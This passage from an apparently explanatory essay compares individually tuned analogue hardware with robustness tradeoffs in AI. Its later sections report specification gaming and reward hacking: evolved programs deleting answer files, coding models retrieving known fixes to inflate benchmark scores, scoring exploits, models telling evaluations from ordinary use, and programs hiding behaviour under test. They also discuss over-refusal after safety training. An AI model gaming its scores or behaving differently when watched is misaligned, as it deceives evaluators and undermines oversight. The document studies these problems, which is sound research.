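Wright and colleagues demonstrated this by using laser pulses passing through a crystal to identify seven spoken vowels. Physics-aware training reached 93% accuracy, while training in simulation reached only about 40%, because the simulation's errors, typically just 1 to 2% for each output value, accumulated from layer to layer. The comparison between the two training methods is more informative than the 93%, since a simple linear classifier solves the vowel task almost perfectly and the test set had only 49 examples.

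The same method trained a vibrating metal plate to recognise handwritten digits with 87% accuracy and a single-transistor circuit with 93%. In a separate simulation, a network of oscillators reached 99.1% even though the model and the simulated device differed by more than 20%. One model might therefore work for a whole batch of similar devices, which would lower *T*. Training still needs a digital computer, so any energy savings come only when the trained device is in use.

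Later researchers have tried to remove the model as well. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review, describes photonic chips that perform backpropagation through the device itself. They send light backwards from the outputs to measure the gradient, which therefore includes the effects of the chip's defects. But engineers still train most photonic networks in software, then calibrate each chip to match. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) also covers methods that infer the right adjustment from small disturbances during ordinary operation.

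### Energy use and supporting circuits

The main reason to accept individual tuning is energy. Analogue in-memory computing, the approach closest to practical use, stores a neural network's weights as the conductances of memory cells. A voltage on a row drives a current through each cell equal to the voltage multiplied by the cell's conductance. The currents in each column add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total into a digital number. Since the weights never leave the memory, the chip saves the energy that a conventional processor uses to move them. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI processor, for models that fit on the chip.

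The energy used per multiplication depends a lot on how it is calculated. The IBM chip in the speech experiment has 64 arrays of 256 by 256 weights and uses 0.86 microjoules when all of them multiply once, or about 0.2 picojoules per multiplication. Recognising one spoken command took an estimated 78.7 microjoules for 120 million multiplications, or about 0.66 picojoules each, because the network left much of each array unused. That estimate also assumes a fast reading mode, but Zolfagharinejad and colleagues measured accuracy in a mode that uses about four times as much energy. They defend the estimate by citing a newer calibration procedure that makes the fast mode similarly precise.

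The Twente device used only about 0.3 microjoules in this experiment, less than half a per cent of the total. Its larger contribution was to make the remaining task easier. In a software comparison, a network that received the device's output used 2.28 million multiplications and performed within one percentage point of a network that used about 5 million on raw sound.

Supporting circuits can use far more power than the device they serve. Escudero, Zolfagharinejad and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Analogue Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks based on Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*, estimated the requirements of a complete small network built from Twente devices:

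| Part | Power | Area |
|---|---|---|
| One Twente device | 50 nanowatts | 1 µm² |
| One converter for an input or control voltage | 1,460 nanowatts | — |
| One output amplifier | 94,000 nanowatts | about 7,000 µm² |

If each of a device's six control voltages has its own converter, the converters together draw about 175 times as much power as the device. An amplifier draws almost 1,900 times as much, though several devices can share one.

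Tuning equipment cancels the saving for a single device, but it may not for a complete network. Escudero and colleagues estimate that a complete analogue network would use about 200 picojoules per calculation in total, less than a hundredth of what a digital network with similar error would use, and take up about a tenth of the area. It would be slower, taking roughly 600 nanoseconds compared with 100. These estimates are for one mathematical function, and the experimenters had only one device connected at a time, using it in place of each device in the network in turn.

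The equipment that searches for settings can be kept outside the device. For the tone discriminator, it has to be external because the population alone takes up 90,000 bits of memory, far more than is worth adding to a circuit of a few dozen cells. External equipment can tune many chips, but it can't retune one already in use elsewhere.

### Drift and recalibration

A tuned device does not stay tuned. The conductance of a memory cell changes after programming, and the changes differ from cell to cell. Karfakis and Gupta simulated two well-known neural networks on arrays of resistive memory, with inexpensive 6-bit converters, one day after programming:

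| Network | Accuracy in ordinary digital form | On the analogue arrays | On the arrays after transforming the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, for images | 84.5% | 37.4% | 82.9% |
| Phi-4, for language | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |

Drift is only one cause of the losses in the third column, which also include programming errors, noise and the coarse converters.

Karfakis and Gupta recovered most of the accuracy without retraining or changing the arrays. A few very large weights or outputs force the hardware to use a coarse scale for all the others, so they mix the numbers before storing them and undo the mixing digitally. For example, this kind of transformation turns a single 8 among 63 zeros into 64 numbers of size 1, which need a much smaller range. For blocks of 64, this takes about five additions per number. Giving each column its own calibration instead would require reference circuits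 about as large as the converters.

This is closer to robustness than to individual tuning, since the mixing doesn't depend on the quirks of any one chip. Hardware-aware training similarly adds simulated errors while a network learns so that it tolerates them later, much as Thompson and Layzell selected circuits that worked on several chips. It can take a lot of computation for large models (Karfakis and Gupta mention training on billions of words or word fragments), but the developer only has to do it once for all the chips that run the model. Some networks tolerate variation even without it. *Human-like working memory signatures emerge from intrinsically plastic artificial neurons* describes a 2025 network of magnetic devices that was trained with the properties of a single device. It still worked when each simulated neuron had different properties within the measured range, though much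 larger variation required adaptation.

How often a chip needs recalibration depends on how its drift slows down. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model of resistive memory in which the average conductance shift grows with the logarithm of time in seconds. The shift between the end of the first day and the end of the first year is then

log(365) / log(86,400) ≈ 0.52

times the shift during the first day. Waiting a day before calibrating would therefore avoid about two thirds of the first year's average drift.

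Average drift is also easier to correct. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) studies another type of memory, which stores charge on insulated transistor gates, and reports that adjusting one read voltage largely compensates for the average loss of charge. The random differences between cells remain. Better materials may reduce both problems. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes memory cells with much less drift and read noise than usual.

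Heat causes faster changes. Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, used a heat gun to warm the analogue chip BrainScaleS-2 from about 40 to 90 °C while it recognised spoken words. Networks trained in simulation were most accurate near the temperature at which the researchers had calibrated the chip. Most of the added error came from consistent shifts, and only a small part from random noise. The shifts went in different directions for different artificial neurons, so one correction for the whole chip can't remove them all.

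Calibrating for the right temperature and training with the real chip in the loop preserved accuracy best. Training entirely on the chip was too slow, so Summ and colleagues started with a network trained in simulation and used the chip only for the last 80 passes through the data. They ran those passes at 40 °C because keeping the chip hot for long enough was impractical. The measurements all come from one chip, but they suggest that a tuned device needs either a steady temperature or a set of stored calibrations.

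Recalibration does not have to repeat the whole search. Escudero and colleagues corrected for temperature, ageing and errors in their model by retraining only the gains after the last layer of devices, leaving the control voltages unchanged. Each of the *n* repeats therefore takes less work than the first tuning, as long as the drift is small enough for the gains to correct.

### Certifying individual devices

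When every chip has the same design, a manufacturer can look for design errors once and then check each copy for defects. Individually tuned chips each have their own design, so a test of one is weaker evidence about the next, and each chip needs more testing. If a device passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one test in a thousand. At five seconds per test, this takes a little over four hours, more than half as long as tuning the tone discriminator. Showing that it fails fewer than one test in a million would take about 174 days. The engineer would also have to repeat the tests at other temperatures and after each retuning.

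Analysis can replace some of these tests even when nobody fully understands the circuit. Each high input resets the tone discriminator's logic, so Thompson and Layzell could almost rule out a sudden change in its behaviour after months of normal operation.

This argument depends mainly on the logic diagram, so a program could check every retuned configuration for the same property and reject those without it. The check would not cover ageing or temperature, but a device could test itself for their effects using known inputs. One five-second test per hour would take about 0.14% of its time, although a fault could go unnoticed for almost an hour. Thompson and Layzell also suggested surrounding a complex circuit with a simpler one that detects its failures and resets it. Engineers might be able to prove that the simpler circuit works even if they can't prove that the complex one does.

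If a reset is not enough, the system could switch to a conventional backup until somebody retunes the device. A backup would defeat the purpose of the tone discriminator, because it would need an estimated 21 cells and the evolved core has only 32. It could be worthwhile for an analogue chip that saves a lot of energy. If the chip uses a fortieth of the energy of its digital backup and the backup does 1% of the work, together they use about 1/29 of the energy the backup would use alone, not counting the backup's idle consumption.

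## What the hardware evidence says about capability and reliability in AI

### Specification gaming

AI researchers often cite evolved circuits as early cases of specification gaming, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. A common source is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which collects 32 anecdotes. In one, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software was applied to a sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so evolution produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, researchers scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, which gave it and the programs it competed against perfect scores. The collection links such cases to AI safety research on reward hacking, where a trained system gains reward through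 a flaw in the scoring.

Thompson's tone discriminator appears in the same collection, but under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions". That seems right, because the circuit did distinguish the tones. Layzell's radio, which never oscillated stably, is a better example of specification gaming.

Like the discriminator, an image classifier that fails when someone slightly alters a photograph has a real but fragile ability. A coding system that looks up the answers to its test resembles the radio, because its score does not reflect an ability to do the task.

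### Can robustness and accuracy conflict in principle?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The attacker may typically change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, *ε*. The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains the network on the result. Researchers report accuracy on ordinary images (clean accuracy) and on attacked ones (robust accuracy).

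Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that this loss may be inevitable, and proved that it is for an artificial task. Each example in the task belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time. It also has *d* weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +*η* for class +1 or −*η* for class −1.

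Suppose *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 2*η*, or 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the attack hardly changes it, and a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

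Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against this attack, every classifier obeys

robust accuracy ≤ (0.95 / 0.05) × clean error rate

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. To exceed 95% on clean examples, a classifier has to follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one, because the strong one is wrong in 5% of examples. After the attack, the weak features wrongly contradict the strong one in the other 95%, and the classifier can't distinguish the two cases.

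The best possible nominal accuracy here is almost 100% and the best possible robust accuracy is 95%, a gap of about five points that better training cannot close. This loss, like the extra gate in Miller and Hartmann's multiplier, has been proven in an artificial setting.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are different. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031.

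If all the classes are at least 2*ε* apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest unaltered image. An attack that moves an image by at most *ε* leaves it within *ε* of its own class and at least *ε* from every other. This argument does not apply to the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented, because its classes overlap.

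The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. It assumes complete knowledge of each class, whereas a network has to learn from a limited sample. Tsipras and colleagues had also anticipated part of the reply, writing that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when training removes those features.

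Yang and colleagues therefore examined the training. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave 83.5% clean accuracy and 43.5% robust accuracy, but the network classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly, so it mainly failed on new images. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved both measures for a related method called TRADES. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Part of the loss in clean accuracy must therefore have come from the training method. Ordinary training with dropout still reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so the rest of the loss could be unavoidable.

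More recent theory supports Yang and colleagues, but its guarantee requires a very large amount of data. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that if a classifier can take any shape, robustness moves the boundary between two classes only a limited distance from its ideal position. The limit is proportional to the attack size *ε* for smooth boundaries and to √*ε* for rougher ones, so an attack a quarter as large reduces the limit to a quarter for smooth boundaries and a half for rougher ones. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the attack is large compared with the weak features. With finite data, the number of examples the guarantee needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If that number is 1/*ε*^(2*d*), ten dimensions and an *ε* of 0.1 require 10^20 examples, and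 even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

### Recent measurements of image classifiers

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table gives the robust classifiers' average loss of clean accuracy in these comparisons, and then for exact matches alone.

| Test | Robust models | Loss, same or similar design | Loss, same design only |
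|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard attack | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The accuracy lost to robustness has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary model then available. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, about 14 points below the best ordinary model of that time. The benchmark and the attack stayed the same, so robustness did not require all of the earlier loss, though better network designs may account for some of the improvement. Bunzel's newest models date from 2024, and the baselines come from published figures rather than new training runs, so the averages only roughly indicate what is possible now.

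The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness varies among robust classifiers, much as the overhead of protection varies widely among conventional chips. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a number of these classifiers on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Two had almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, 75.3% and 75.0%, but under a standard set of attacks the first scored 38.8% and the second, a smaller network, scored 53.6%.

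A large training run can make a model more robust with almost no loss of accuracy on a particular benchmark. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on attacked images from the start. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% on attacked ones, compared with 76.6% and 0% for OpenAI's original. But the robust model kept its accuracy partly through more computing. It was larger and learned from more data, and Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much computation.

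ImageNet alone also doesn't fully measure this model's performance. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, was 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for the original model. On sketches, it scored 68.3%, compared with 61.0% for the original. These differences may come from the new training data as much as from robustness. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that methods that use less compute by adapting an existing model still tend to lose clean accuracy, and proposes a way to lose less.

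Robust accuracy remains well below clean accuracy, but some of the shortfall comes from errors in the test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. People also failed to classify many of the attacked images that the network got wrong, because the attack had changed what the images showed and the original labels were no longer correct.

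### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the loss of ability that researchers attribute to safety training, such as teaching a language model to refuse harmful requests. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces its study to Askell and colleagues in 2021. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

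on tests of general ability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the comparison should bring models to a fixed safety target, much as a price of robustness needs a stated operating envelope. Otherwise a method can look cheap because it achieves little safety.

Early measurements showed losses in capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Huang and colleagues later compared two datasets for safety training on a reasoning model. The dataset that produced the safer model also reduced its general abilities more.

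The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss, but results with other methods make this doubtful. *Mitigating Safety Tax* cites one study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability, and another that left the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *SAVeR²* (2026), whose method aims to avoid the loss, counts the tax as zero if reasoning does not get worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that one must suffer.

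A before-and-after difference also reflects several causes. Further training on almost any narrow set of examples can make a model forget other skills, so a fair comparison needs a second model given the same amount of extra training on harmless material. Some abilities may be hidden rather than lost. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews the hypothesis that safety training changes refusals more than knowledge and finds supporting evidence only for selected models and settings. If a model refuses a chemistry question it could answer, its score falls, but retraining might easily recover the ability.

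Even a well-measured tax applies to only one training method, so it is more like the extra resources needed to triplicate a router than like CR, the fewest resources any robust design needs. Nobody has proved an equivalent of the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues for a language model's general abilities, or that the lowest possible tax is zero.

### Scores that models did not earn

Coding benchmarks give AI systems real software bugs to fix. The bugs usually come from public projects, so the correct fix may be online or in the project's stored history. NIST, the US standards agency, calls using such a fix "solution contamination" and points out that a programmer facing a new bug would have no existing solution to look up.

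In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding company Cursor, Jain measured the effect of reward hacking on scores in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 tasks. An automated audit found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Jain deleted the project histories and blocked most internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

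If the audit was accurate, Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the answers to about 55% of all the tasks (63% of 87.1%), yet its score fell by only 14 points. Assuming its other results stayed the same, it could solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answers, so a system that cheats on a task may still be able to do it.

Jain's figures for a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, indicate how much of the progress between models survives a stricter test:

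| Model, at its highest setting | Ordinary test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Gain | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |

About 40% of the apparent gain remained under the strict test. The other 60% was mostly measurement error, like the full adders that worked only in Žaloudek and Sekanina's fast simulator, so losing it should not count as a sacrifice for reliability. The test may also have removed some real ability, because it blocked legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. But it could not stop a model from remembering a fix it had seen in training.

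Corrections of this kind vary widely in size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early case in which removing suspect tasks cut a system's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. NIST reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

Asking AI systems for honest work does little to prevent reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 57.1% of the judgments of the submitted solutions found reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results reduced the rate by only about six percentage points. Longer searches can make reward hacking worse. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between success on the scored task and success on the real one grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Similarly, pressure to use fewer transistors increased the share of false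 successes among evolved adders.

AI systems can still perform well on stricter tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and graded every solution in a clean environment, and the leading systems still solved almost all of the tasks. Better tasks and newer models probably both contributed. These experiments changed the tests or the instructions, not the models, so they can't establish how much ability a model would lose if it were trained not to exploit its score.

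### Where the analogy fails

An engineer can list a circuit's operating envelope, as Thompson did with seven conditions, and a few tests give some evidence about the conditions between those tested. The image attacks can be tested in a similar way because they have a defined maximum size. This is one reason the dispute over robustness is the closest parallel to the circuits. But Yang and colleagues warn that such small pixel changes are only a small part of the possible attacks.

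A general AI system has no comparable list of operating conditions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words, and adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. The system may also use tools and encounter situations that did not exist when its developers tested it. Its developers can still state how much performance they give up to make it robust on a defined task against a defined set of attacks, but they cannot do this for reliability in general.

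The sacrifices are also harder to measure in AI than in hardware. Counts of cells can be misleading, as the tone discriminator's unused flip-flops showed, but two engineers who agree on what to include will get the same number. Measured capability depends on the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues' model, for example, was better than the original on some sets of images and worse on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation group METR, uses a broader measure, the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

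Reward hacking can change that measure greatly. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR estimated 11.3 hours for one OpenAI model when it counted detected exploits as failures. Counting them as successes pushed the result beyond the reliable range. Computing time and energy are easier to compare, so the clearest parallels with hardware concern how much of each it takes to train and run a robust system.

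Finally, a language model can sometimes tell an evaluation from ordinary use, which a circuit cannot do. A finished circuit may pass because of a peculiarity of the test, as the OR gate did when its inputs came in the usual order, but it behaves the same way whenever those physical conditions recur. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites work by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro identified evaluations with an AUC of 0.83, meaning that, given one evaluation and one ordinary conversation, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Jain describes an agent that failed to reproduce a bug, inferred that somebody had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

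Evolution can produce a simpler version of this without any understanding of the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment by Charles Ofria with self-copying computer programs. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested each mutant separately and removed any that was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to pass by not copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but some programs still passed by using their speed-up only part of the time. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment. The equivalent for an AI system would be to monitor it in ordinary use as well as test it beforehand.
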